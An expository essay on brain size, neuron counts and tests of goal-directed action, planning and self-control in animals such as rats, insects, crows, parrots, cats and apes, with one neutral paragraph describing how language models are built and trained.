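# Brain Size and Planning Across Species, and What They Imply for AI Agency

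## How brains are measured and species compared

Comparative cognition is the study of how mental abilities differ between species, and one of its oldest questions is whether animals with bigger brains are more intelligent. Some comparisons suggest that they are, but others count against the idea. A chimpanzee's brain has more than 25 times the volume of a raven's, yet both species pass some tests of planning for a future need, and ravens do as well as chimpanzees on a test of self-control, as Chappell noted in *Bird brains* (2016). Either brain size matters less than one would expect, or volume and weight are poor measures of what does matter.

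### Absolute size, relative size and the encephalization quotient

Absolute brain size is the mass or volume of a brain, with no correction for body size. It is easy to measure, but large animals have large brains, and an African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Relative brain size is the size of a brain compared with the size expected for an animal of that body mass. The reasoning is that every animal needs part of its brain to run its body, so only the excess is available for other things.

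The best-known version is the encephalization quotient, or EQ, which the American neuroscientist Harry Jerison developed around 1970. Jerison fitted a curve to the brain and body masses of mammals, then divided each animal's actual brain mass by the mass on the curve:

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)), with both masses in grams

An EQ of 1 therefore means that an animal's brain is as heavy as expected for a mammal of its size. Expected brain weight rises with the two-thirds power of body weight, so an animal eight times as heavy as another is expected to have a brain only four times as heavy.

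For a 70-kilogram person, body mass in grams to the power of two-thirds is about 1,700, and multiplying that by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of 204 grams. A real human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so the EQ is 6.6. For a 3,185-kilogram elephant, the expected brain mass is about 2,600 grams. The species table in *Brain Mass and Encephalization Quotients in the Domestic Industrial Pig (Sus scrofa)* gives the actual mass as 4,927 grams, so the EQ is 1.9. Published EQs for the elephant vary considerably, however. The same table lists 1.67, *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) quotes 1.3, and *Aging*, a review of elephant biology, gives about 2.0. Differences in body mass alone can produce a spread like this. For a five-tonne elephant with a 4,619-gram brain, Jerison's formula gives an EQ of 1.3.

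EQ's dependence on body size is a weakness. In the pig study, day-old piglets had an EQ of 2.42, close to the chimpanzee's 2.48, while adult pigs had an EQ of 0.38. EQ falls because a pig's body grows proportionally more than its brain, not because the pig becomes less intelligent. EQ also ranks capuchin monkeys above the great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel, the neuroscientist behind the elephant work, argues in *Embodied (Embrained?) Cognitive Evolution, at Last!* against dividing brain size by body mass, because this adds noise and favours small-bodied species. She also argues against using brain size itself to predict ability. Researchers used brain volume for decades because they wrongly assumed that it reflected the number of neurons, the cells that carry and process signals.

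### Counting neurons

The usual way of counting neurons is the isotropic fractionator, which Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues used it in *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017). They cut each brain into its main parts, weighed them and ground each part in detergent until only loose cell nuclei remained, suspended in the liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so counting the nuclei gives the number of cells. Shaking the liquid spreads the nuclei evenly (hence "isotropic"), so a small sample represents the whole. The researchers stained the nuclei with a dye that binds to DNA and counted them under a microscope in chambers of known volume, usually in four samples of 60 to 300 nuclei each.

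A second stain distinguishes neurons from other cells. It is an antibody that attaches to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of nearly all neurons. The researchers checked at least 500 nuclei to see what fraction contained NeuN. For example, if 100 nanolitres contain 150 nuclei and the whole suspension fills 100 millilitres, a million times as much, the tissue held 150 million cells. If 40% of the nuclei contain NeuN, 60 million of those cells were neurons.

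Repeated samples from one brain usually differ by less than 10%. The method also agrees with stereology, an older method in which researchers count cells in thin slices and extrapolate. In *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number*, Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014) used the fractionator on the visual cortex from one half of a chimpanzee's brain and stereology on the visual cortex from the other half, and got similar totals.

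The main weakness of these neuron counts is that they come from very few brains. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues had one or two animals per species, counted half of each brain and doubled the result. Even the human figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four brains with that much variation only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same technique on five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an uncertainty range of about 61 to 73 billion. Nobody has explained the difference between the two averages. For the human cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion. A tenfold difference between two species is therefore reliable, but a difference of a quarter may not be real.

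### Why bird and primate brains hold more neurons per gram

Species often differ widely in their number of cortical neurons, and the species with the larger brain often has fewer. Jardim-Messeder and colleagues found 251 million neurons in the cerebral cortex of a brown bear and 250 million in that of a cat, although the bear's cortex weighed nine times as much. Raccoons, with brains the size of a cat's, had 438 million.

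Birds have no layered cortex, but the upper part of their forebrain does comparable work. Anatomists call this region the pallium in both birds and mammals, and in mammals it includes the cerebral cortex. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) reported in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and corvids, the crow family, also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium.

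The table below compares some of these animals. The rat and macaque figures are counts that Herculano-Houzel's group published in 2006 and 2007. The chimpanzee's whole-brain figure is an estimate based on the relation between brain mass and neuron number in other primates, and its cortical figure is twice the 2016 count of a single hemisphere by Christine Collins and colleagues. For the honeybee, *Arthropod spatial cognition* gives 810,000 neurons, and *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* gives 960,000.

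| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the pallium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16.3 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Chimpanzee | about 28 billion (estimate) | 7.4 billion | Estimate from other primates; Collins and colleagues |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion | Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion | Olkowicz and colleagues |
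| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion | Herculano-Houzel's group, 2007 |
| Raven | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion | Olkowicz and colleagues |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 251 million | Jardim-Messeder and colleagues |
| Rat | 200 million | 31 million | Herculano-Houzel's group, 2006 |
| Honeybee | 810,000 to 960,000 | no pallium | *Arthropod spatial cognition*; *The Bee as a Model to Investigate Brain and Behavioural Asymmetries* |

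The two columns rank the species quite differently, mostly because of the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. It holds nearly all of the elephant's neurons. The table only partly explains how the raven got the same test score as the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee's brain is 25 times larger by volume, and although the difference in pallial neurons is smaller, it is still sixfold.

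In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) traced how these differences arose. They counted neurons in 107 species of reptile and 37 of bird, and added earlier counts to cover 251 species in total. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as a reptile of the same body mass would. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird that weighs 4.5 grams. The researchers found only four major increases in more than 300 million years: one at the origin of mammals, one at the origin of birds, one in monkeys and apes, and one in the core land birds, which include parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks. The best-fitting model places monkeys, apes and core land birds in a single high-density group.

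Primates and birds have small neurons, which fairly clearly explains how so many fit into a gram of brain. In most mammals, cortices with more neurons also have larger neurons, so cortical mass increases faster than the number of neurons. Primates have more neurons per gram of cortex than other mammals with a cortex of the same mass, and birds' neurons are even smaller.

Why they evolved this way is harder to say. Chappell points to flight, which is harder for a heavier animal. Kverková and colleagues point to energy. Neurons use a lot of it even at rest, and a warm-blooded animal already uses so much that adding more neurons increases its total by only a small proportion. The naked mole-rat fits this account, since it regulates its temperature badly and the neurons in its forebrain are about as sparse as a reptile's. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron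 counts, and other issues*, are unconvinced, because several groups of dinosaurs were probably warm-blooded for well over a hundred million years and kept small brains, and some cold-blooded fishes have densely packed neurons. Neither flight nor warm-bloodedness can account for monkeys and apes, which do not fly and are no more warm-blooded than other mammals.

Neurons may also differ in energy use across species. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* (Rössler and Auersperg, 2022) reports that pigeon neurons use about a third as much glucose as mammalian ones.

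### Comparing species that are related

Suppose someone tests ten species of crow and ten of pigeon, and finds that the crows have more neurons and solve more puzzles. This is closer to one independent observation than to twenty, but an ordinary regression, which fits a line through the points on a graph, treats it as twenty. Crows resemble each other because they inherited their brains and habits from a common ancestor, which differed from the ancestor of pigeons in diet, social life and many other ways besides neurons.

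A phylogenetic regression accounts for shared ancestry. The analyst uses a dated family tree to work out how similar two species' departures from the fitted line should be through inheritance alone, based on how long the species shared a line of descent. Close relatives then count as partly the same observation. The analyst also estimates a quantity called lambda from the data, which sets how much the tree matters. When lambda is 0, the regression treats species as independent, and when it is 1, it treats their departures from the line as being as similar as they would be if the trait had drifted at random along the branches.

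Kverková and colleagues used this method to test whether animals with large brains for their bodies also have densely packed neurons for their brain size. They found this link in birds and within primates, but no reliable link across mammals as a whole. When only skulls have been measured, relative brain size is therefore a fair stand-in for neuron number in studies of birds but a poor one in most studies of mammals.

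Researchers usually report the strength of such a relationship as r squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that the fitted line predicts from the other. It ranges from 0, when the line predicts none of the variation, to 1, when every species falls exactly on the line. A correlation of 0.5 gives an r squared of 0.25, which leaves three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

Caspar and colleagues argue that a raw neuron count exaggerates how many neurons are left for thinking, because neuron number closely tracks body mass and some neurons therefore probably serve the body. Within mammals, body mass accounts for about 80% of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons (an r squared of about 0.8), and within primates for about 90%. The figure is 60% for all birds and 88% for parrots and songbirds. Humans and ravens have about as many neurons as one would predict from their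 body mass and their branch of the family tree.

The argument is reasonable, but r squared can't settle it, because the same 90% would appear whether large bodies need more neurons or large animals can get enough food to support more. The argument also doesn't address Herculano-Houzel's best evidence, which comes from comparisons between branches. Crows and large parrots have about as many pallial neurons as macaques and comparable abilities, despite their much smaller bodies. Caspar and colleagues' more serious objection is that there is little evidence. They knew of only one study that had tested neuron counts against behaviour using both measured counts and phylogenetic statistics. Results within single species conflict, with a link in guppies bred for different brain sizes but none in laboratory mice.

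### Scale, architecture and ecology

There are three competing explanations for why animals differ in what they can do. The first is scale, the idea that more neurons, above all in the pallium, give an animal more ability, whatever its ancestry or way of life. The second is architecture, meaning how the parts of a brain are connected and what each part does. Kverková and colleagues list connections, the distance between neurons and signal speed alongside neuron number as factors that determine processing capacity, and two brains with the same number of neurons could differ in the other three. The third is ecology. An animal that must find scattered food or outwit rivals may evolve a particular skill without any gain in general intelligence, and may fail a laboratory test unrelated to its life.

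Brain size, neuron count, wiring and habitat could each explain why some species plan better than others. They are hard to separate because they rarely change one at a time as species evolve. It helps to study cases where the explanations predict different results, such as a small-brained species in a demanding habitat, or two distantly related lineages with similar neuron counts but different wiring.

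A similar question about scale arises for language models, which are AI systems that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. A language model is a network of simple computing units. Its parameters, often many billions of numbers, set how strongly one unit affects another, so they are closer to the connections between neurons than to the neurons themselves. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next fragment throughout a vast amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the algorithm makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. A model's scale is its number of parameters together with the data and computation used to train it. Developers can increase that scale while keeping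 the architecture and training method fixed, which is not possible in experiments on ravens and chimpanzees.

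## Goal-directed action, planning and long-horizon behaviour

A squirrel that buries acorns in autumn may not eat them until winter, while a rat that presses a lever in a laboratory gets its food within seconds. Yet psychologists have much stronger evidence that the rat knows what its action is for. To compare species fairly, we have to distinguish between goal-directed action, planning and long-horizon behaviour.

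Goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action brings about and currently wanting that outcome. Planning is working out what different sequences of actions would lead to, then using that to choose what to do. Long-horizon behaviour is behaviour whose payoff comes long after it begins, whether or not the animal foresees it. A rat that wants a pellet can press a lever to get it without comparing any sequences, so it can act towards a goal without planning. A chess player can compare several lines of play and move within a minute, so planning doesn't require a long project. A young bird on its first migration may fly for weeks towards a place it has never seen, so it probably isn't picturing the destination.

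### Wanting the outcome and knowing its cause

*Actions and Habits* (Dickinson and Pérez, 2018) sets two criteria for a goal-directed action. The desire criterion requires that the animal act because it wants the outcome, so it should act less once the outcome loses its value. The belief criterion requires that the animal act because it believes the action causes the outcome, so the loss of value should affect the action through that belief. An action that doesn't meet both criteria is a habit, which the surroundings trigger more or less directly.

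The classic test of the desire criterion is outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. The researchers then used illness to turn one group against the food it had worked for and a control group against the free food. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe rats that received an injection of lithium chloride after eating sucrose pellets and ate fewer pellets after several such pairings.

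Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

The test had to withhold the food because a rat that still received pellets could have learned during the test that pressing led to something unpleasant. Without pellets, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now bad. The control group rules out the possibility that illness simply makes rats less active or less interested in eating. Those rats had also been ill, and a later test showed that their aversion was about as strong.

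To test the belief criterion, experimenters often break the link between action and outcome. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a review of goal-directed behaviour, describes the usual procedure, in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts to receive the same food whether or not it presses. The animal presses less, although nothing has made the food less attractive.

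An animal can pass both kinds of test early in training and fail them later. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press for a chocolate or vanilla drink. Some mice had two days on the final reward schedule and others had seven. Before one test, each mouse drank its fill of the flavour it had been earning, and before another it drank its fill of the other flavour. Mice with two days of practice pressed less when they were full of the earned flavour, while mice with seven days pressed about equally in both tests. The researchers then reversed the rule, so that a drink came every 20 seconds but each press restarted the clock. The mice with more practice pressed more and so got fewer drinks. When the researchers silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, those mice became sensitive again to both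 the drop in the drink's value and the reversed rule.

This complicates comparisons between species, because five extra days of training can change a mouse's test result without changing its brain size. Passing a devaluation test is therefore more informative than failing one, since a species could fail simply because the animals tested had trained for too long. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López et al., 2026) adds that researchers can also mistake a goal-directed action for a habit if the procedure does too little to reduce the value of the outcome.

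### Animals with much smaller brains

A honeybee has about a two-hundredth as many neurons as a rat, yet bees react when a reward loses value. Mizunami (2021), in *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?*, reviews evidence from crickets, honeybees and fruit flies. Thirsty crickets that had learned to associate a smell with water preferred that smell in a later test, but not if they had first drunk their fill. Four training trials in one day produced this flexible response. After four trials a day for three days, the crickets went to the smell even when they weren't thirsty. Twelve trials in one day did not have the full effect, so the spacing of the trials mattered as well as the number.

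The crickets seem to meet something like the desire criterion, but these experiments can't show that they meet the belief criterion, because water followed the smell regardless of what the cricket did. Psychologists call this Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another rather than that its own action has an effect.

*Goal-directed behavior in Tenebrio molitor larvae* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2024) tested whether mealworms, the larvae of a beetle, show goal-directed behaviour. The researchers trained 27 of them in a Y-shaped maze with a slice of apple at the end of one arm. A day later, 20 still chose that arm in at least four of five trials. In a separate dish, ten of these larvae then received a drop of lemon after eating apple, and the other ten received it after eating wheat bran. When they returned to the maze, now without food, none of the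 larvae given lemon after apple chose the old arm on the first trial, while all of the others did. Over five trials, the lemon-after-apple group chose that arm 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the other group.

The difference is striking for an insect larva, though it comes from only ten animals per group. Dissegna and colleagues argue that the larvae had learned what their choice of arm would bring, because the two arms looked identical and so neither had a distinctive feature that could itself become attractive. This makes a Pavlovian explanation less likely, but they did not report the more direct test, in which a larva would get apple whichever way it turned. Insects can clearly adjust their behaviour to the current value of food, but we don't yet know whether they also understand that their own action produces it.

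### How planning differs from habit

Researchers who build mathematical models of learning draw a similar distinction between model-free and model-based choice. A model-free chooser stores a score for each action and updates it after every attempt:

new score = old score + learning rate × (reward received − old score)

A model-based chooser stores what each action leads to, and works out the action's worth when it needs to choose:

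value of action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × current value of the outcome)

Suppose a pellet is worth 1, pressing the lever always produces one, and the learning rate is 0.1. After long training, the model-based and model-free choosers both value pressing at 1. The pellet then makes the animal ill, away from the lever, and its worth falls to −1. The model-based chooser immediately values pressing at −1, but the model-free chooser still values it at 1 because the animal has not pressed since. The first unrewarded press in the test lowers the model-free value to 0.9, as it does in the control group. Purely model-free rats would therefore behave the same in both groups, but Adams and Dickinson found that the groups behaved differently.

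Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) connect the two vocabularies in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. They give the example of a learner driver, who at first plans each manoeuvre but later changes gear without thinking. The two ideas don't match perfectly, however. To pass a devaluation test, a rat needs to look only one step ahead, from the lever to the pellet. Full planning means predicting the situation each action would produce, then the situation the next action would produce from there, and comparing whole sequences.

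The work of planning grows quickly with the number of steps considered. A foraging animal that will pass four junctions, with three paths at each, has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible routes. With ten junctions, it would have 59,049. An animal that looks only at the next step can easily choose badly, because the most promising first path may lead to poor ground. Comparing all 81 routes by imagining each from the start takes 81 × 4 = 324 predictions. If the animal remembers the parts that routes share, it needs only 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 predictions, but it has to hold more in memory.

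The main reason to expect capacity to matter for planning is that a brain that can make more predictions, or hold more of them at once, can look further ahead. Accuracy matters too, because errors accumulate along a route. If each prediction is right 90% of the time, all four predictions on a four-step route are right about 66% of the time. If each is right 95% of the time, the figure rises to about 81%.

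But the same arithmetic limits how much extra capacity helps. When each further step triples the number of routes, an animal that can examine ten times as many routes can plan only about two steps further. Even on the generous assumption that the number of routes an animal can examine rises in proportion to its pallial neurons, the chimpanzee's sixfold advantage over the raven would be worth less than two extra steps. Over four steps, an animal that can tell which of three paths to ignore at each junction has only 16 routes to compare instead of 81. That ability may depend more on good wiring or relevant experience than on the number of neurons.

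Planning also takes time, and delay can be dangerous when a predator is close. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* models the choice between habit and calculation as a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A fast habit may be the better option when conditions are stable, even for an animal that can plan.

### Long projects in nature

Migration, food storage and dam building bring benefits long after they begin, but none of them requires the animal to foresee those benefits. Suddendorf and Corballis point out in *The evolution of foresight* (2007) that a hibernating animal may hoard food for winter without ever having lived through one. Natural selection can produce hoarding if the ancestors that hoarded survived more often, just as it can produce animals that store body fat. A beaver's dam creates a pond that suits the beaver, but this doesn't tell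 us whether the beaver builds the dam to get the pond. To find out, someone would have to change the pond's value to the beaver, or break the connection between building and having a pond, and see whether the beaver still built.

Suddendorf and Corballis describe an experiment in which rats stored food at places in a maze where it repeatedly spoiled or disappeared. The rats learned to avoid those places when collecting food, but they kept storing food there. They evidently knew something about what happened at each place but did not use that knowledge when storing. Similarly, young scrub jays hide all kinds of objects well before they start to retrieve any.

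Adult jays are more flexible. Those that have stolen from other birds' stores later move their own food if another bird watched them hide it, while those without that experience do not. An inherited habit of storing food can evidently coexist with learning how to protect it, so the same behaviour can be partly instinctive and partly flexible.

The digger wasp is the standard example of an animal that only appears to know what it is doing. She digs a burrow, paralyses a cricket for her young to eat, leaves it at the entrance and inspects the burrow before dragging the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the familiar version, which the engineer Dean Wooldridge published in 1963 and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made famous, she repeated this forty times. The cognitive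 scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, after the wasp's genus, *Sphex*.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origins and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, as he reported in 1879. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw a wasp of a related species do the same after four to seven moves. Wooldridge's probable source, a 1931 book by H. G. Wells and two co-authors, gave the Peckhams' result directly after Fabre's, but Wooldridge left it out.

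In the most systematic test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the routine every time, ten broke out of it, five stopped looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may have a purpose. Brockmann thought that re-entering the nest helps a wasp avoid getting prey stuck, and Walter Teschner had earlier noted that some wasps go inside to turn round.

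Keijzer's history is a good reason to stop using the wasp as proof that insects are rigid, but it is not evidence that wasps plan. A wasp could drop a step after several failures without any idea of what the burrow is for. Gerard Baerends's work around 1940 on another digger wasp, *Ammophila*, is more impressive. A female looks after several nests at once. She inspects a nest and then brings more or fewer caterpillars, depending on how many are left and how large the larva has grown. Baerends altered the contents of artificial nests and showed that one inspection could affect what the wasp did for the rest of that day and even the next. The wasp adjusts work that lasts for days to the state of each nest, but nobody has shown that she foresees an adult wasp coming out of it.

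### Acting for a need not yet felt

To find evidence of foresight beyond food storing, many psychologists have looked for an animal that prepares for a need it does not have yet, such as one that saves water when it is not thirsty. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the work of Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, is that only humans can do this. On this view, other animals cannot set aside their present hunger, thirst or fear and imagine a future in which they want something different. In *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (1997), Suddendorf and Corballis made the idea part of a larger argument that animals' current drives confine them to the present.

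The hypothesis matters for long plans because an animal that could imagine next week, but not being hungry then, would have little reason to prepare for it. Suddendorf and Corballis exclude largely instinctive behaviour, so food storage does not by itself count as a counterexample. They argue in their 2007 article that a convincing test would control the animal's present need, let it provide for a different future need, and use an action that is not typical of its species. Success with several needs, such as hunger, thirst and warmth, would make the hypothesis increasingly hard to defend. They did not accept as sufficient the evidence that apes save tools for later use, because the apes probably already wanted the food reward when they saved the tools.

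Experiments with laboratory rats make some version of the hypothesis plausible, because rats can have trouble adjusting even to a need that has already changed. Balleine and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which rats performed two actions in sequence for food pellets. After the rats had eaten their fill of ordinary food, they performed the second action less but the first as much as before. They cut back on the first action only if they had also tasted the pellets while full. The 2005 study found a similar pattern with taste aversion. Thirsty rats that had been ill after drinking sucrose had to taste it again before they reduced the earlier of two actions. Apparently the rats had to experience an outcome's value in their new condition, at least for actions further from the reward. Robert Rescorla had found a devaluation effect without such tasting, but his rats could reach the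 food directly after acting, which may explain the difference.

An animal that has to feel a change in value before acting on it seems unlikely to prepare for one. This is an inference about rats, though, and provides little evidence about apes or crows. Corballis and Suddendorf, the two psychologists who popularised the hypothesis, came to disagree about it. According to Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence*, Corballis later sided with researchers who credit animals with mental time travel, while Suddendorf continued to stress how narrow the animals' abilities are.

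An animal can plan without anticipating needs it does not yet feel. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis holds that non-human animals cannot anticipate such needs, and *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* (2015) describes disproof of the hypothesis as the "gold standard" in much research on animal planning. A hungry animal that compares 81 routes to a meal is planning, but it would fail this test if it could not imagine being thirsty tomorrow.

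### What agency adds

Agency is the capacity to select and adjust one's own actions in pursuit of goals. It is a property of the animal, whereas goal-directedness is a property of a particular action. The same mouse can press a lever to reach a goal one day and out of habit a week later. An animal has more agency if it can pursue many different goals, choose between them when they conflict, and find another way to reach a goal when something blocks the first. It can do all of this without planning ahead, but planning extends its agency by letting it reject a bad course of action before trying it.

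Intuition is a poor guide to how much agency an animal has. Keijzer suggests that the wasp story is so memorable because people switch abruptly from seeing an agent to seeing a mechanism once an experimenter seems to control everything the wasp does. He cites an experiment in which moving shapes that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers could start the display themselves, even though the shapes moved in the same way.

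People can also overestimate planning when a behaviour takes a long time, because a project that takes months looks like the work of a mind that can see months ahead. Evolution can produce such behaviour without foresight, by favouring animals that begin at the right time of year. Evidence of planning has to come from how behaviour changes when its likely consequences change. The rats in the maze were storing food for a future meal but kept putting it where it would spoil, while mice with two days' practice at a lever adjusted to a drink's lower value in a ten-minute test.

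## Self-control and absolute brain size

The strongest evidence that larger brains make animals more capable comes from tests of self-control, which here means holding back a tempting but unhelpful action. Self-control is much simpler than planning, but planning depends on it. An animal that always grabs the nearest food will abandon any plan that begins with moving away from that food.

In *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014), MacLean, Hare and colleagues gave two such tests to 567 animals from 36 species: 23 primates, seven birds and six other mammals, including dogs, wolves and Asian elephants. Researchers around the world followed the same procedures, whereas earlier comparisons had mostly pooled results from unrelated experiments or used brain size itself as a stand-in for intelligence.

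### Two tests and 36 species

In the A-not-B test, an animal faces three containers in a row. It watches someone hide food in container A, at one end, and has to find it there three times running. The experimenter then puts food in A again but moves it, in full view, to container B at the other end. To get the food, the animal must resist going back to A, where it found food before. The 344 animals tested, from 27 species, each had only one such trial, so a species' score was the percentage of its animals that searched B first.

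In the cylinder test, 439 animals from 32 species tried to get food from the middle of a tube with an opening at each end. The animal practises on an opaque tube until it reaches in through an opening on four out of five trials. The experimenter then replaces the opaque tube with a transparent one for ten trials. The animal can now see the food straight ahead, and it fails a trial if it bumps into the wall before going round to an opening.

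Species that did well on one test tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.53 across the 23 species that took both. MacLean and colleagues therefore averaged the two results into a composite score. In phylogenetic regressions, absolute brain volume accounted for 43% to 60% of the variation between species in cylinder and composite scores. Their main measure of relative brain size, based on the species in their sample, accounted for 3% of the variation in composite scores, while EQ accounted for 33%.

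The Asian elephant had the largest brain in the sample and the lowest score on the A-not-B test. Brain volume was only weakly related to A-not-B scores when the elephant was included, but strongly related when it was excluded. Excluding a species after seeing the result is a reason for caution, although MacLean and colleagues reported both analyses and warned against relying on a single test. Among non-primates, brain volume did not reliably predict A-not-B scores even without the elephant, but it still predicted cylinder and composite scores.

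Among primates alone, absolute brain volume predicted scores even better, accounting for 55% to 68% of the variation, compared with 18% to 30% for relative brain size. But diet breadth, the number of food categories a species eats, predicted scores at least as well. Together, diet breadth and brain volume accounted for 80% of the variation in composite scores. Diet breadth explained 59% of the variation left over after brain volume, while brain volume explained 28% of the variation left over after diet breadth. This comparison rests on about 14 species, so the exact figures may not hold up, but brain volume was not clearly the most important factor even in the group where it predicted scores best.

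Group size did not predict self-control, although many researchers had expected it to drive the evolution of primate intelligence. MacLean and colleagues also mention that lemur species living in larger groups are more sensitive to where a competitor for food is looking, but no better at a non-social test of self-control. Social life may therefore improve some skills but not others.

### Crows, parrots and cats

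None of the seven bird species belonged to *Corvus*, the genus that includes ravens and crows. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports cylinder test results for five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. The ravens succeeded on every trial, the jackdaws on 97% and the New Caledonian crows on 92%. In the 2014 study, chimpanzees had scored 100%, orangutans 99%, bonobos 95% and gorillas 94%.

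A jackdaw's brain is about 5 cubic centimetres and a gorilla's about 490, so absolute brain size cannot explain why the jackdaws did slightly better. But when Kabadayi and colleagues combined their three species with the seven bird species from the 2014 study, larger-brained birds scored higher, and absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than relative volume did. Chappell concluded that absolute brain size matters within a group of related animals but can't account for differences between groups.

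Neuron number seemed to explain why crows do well despite their small brains, because birds fit so many neurons into a small space. If so, large parrots should do about as well as crows. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation?*, tested 38 parrots of four species and found that they succeeded on only 45% of trials. Species averages ranged from 33% in blue-headed macaws to 59% in great green macaws.

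The table below compares cylinder scores with the neuron counts given earlier. The macaw row uses the neuron count of a related species, the blue-and-yellow macaw.

| Animal | Success on the cylinder test | Neurons in the pallium | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 7.4 billion | MacLean and colleagues |
| Raven | 100% | 1.2 billion | Kabadayi and colleagues, 2016 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 1.7 billion | MacLean and colleagues |
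| Great green macaw | 59% | 1.9 billion | Kabadayi and colleagues, 2017 |

These four animals are not a representative sample, but neuron number alone doesn't predict the order of their scores. The chimpanzee and the raven both reached the maximum score, so the test cannot show whether the chimpanzee's extra neurons give it an advantage.

The parrots' low scores may partly reflect the test. In some of the failures, the parrot touched the tube well away from the food, as if exploring it. When the researchers counted only touches aimed at the food, the great green macaws' score rose from 59% to 77% and the blue-throated macaws' from 51% to 67%. The scores of the African grey parrots and blue-headed macaws hardly changed, but those birds were all about a year old, and their self-control may not have fully developed. Unfamiliarity with transparent surfaces is a less likely explanation for the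 low scores, because all the parrots had spent two months taking other tests through a clear plastic panel.

Learning speed is probably a more serious problem. The great green macaws were almost perfect from about the sixth trial, so their average over ten trials partly measures how quickly they learned. Four of the seven bird species in the 2014 study also improved over the trials. In a marmoset experiment cited in the parrot study, depleting serotonin in the prefrontal cortex made it harder for the monkeys to learn to reach round a transparent barrier, but had no effect once they had learned the task. A species that scores badly may therefore be slow to apply what it learned from the opaque tube to the transparent one, rather than poor at stopping itself.

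Even the size of the tube can make a large difference. Bobrowicz and Osvath (2018), in *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation*, tested eight pet cats with four tubes. The cats succeeded on 98.75% of trials with a large glass tube and 97.5% with a large plastic one, level with great apes. With small tubes, which they could reach into only with a paw, they succeeded on 83.75% in glass and 73.75% in plastic. Practice can't explain the difference, since the cats used the large glass tube first.

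In a follow-up with a flat transparent barrier, seven of the cats succeeded on 96% to 97% of trials when the food was 4.5 centimetres behind the barrier, but on only 47% to 63% when it touched the barrier. Moving the food a few centimetres changed the cats' score by more than the 23-percentage-point gap between chimpanzees and wolves in the 2014 study. Cats have a thirtieth as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, but they can appear either to match chimpanzees or to fall well behind them, depending on which tube the experimenter uses.

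MacLean and colleagues have some evidence that their scores are reliable. When different researchers tested separate populations of the same species, the cylinder scores correlated at 0.95 across five species, so differences between laboratories probably don't explain the results. The correlation doesn't show that the test measures self-control equally well in every species, because a tube that is awkward for one species will be awkward for it in every laboratory.

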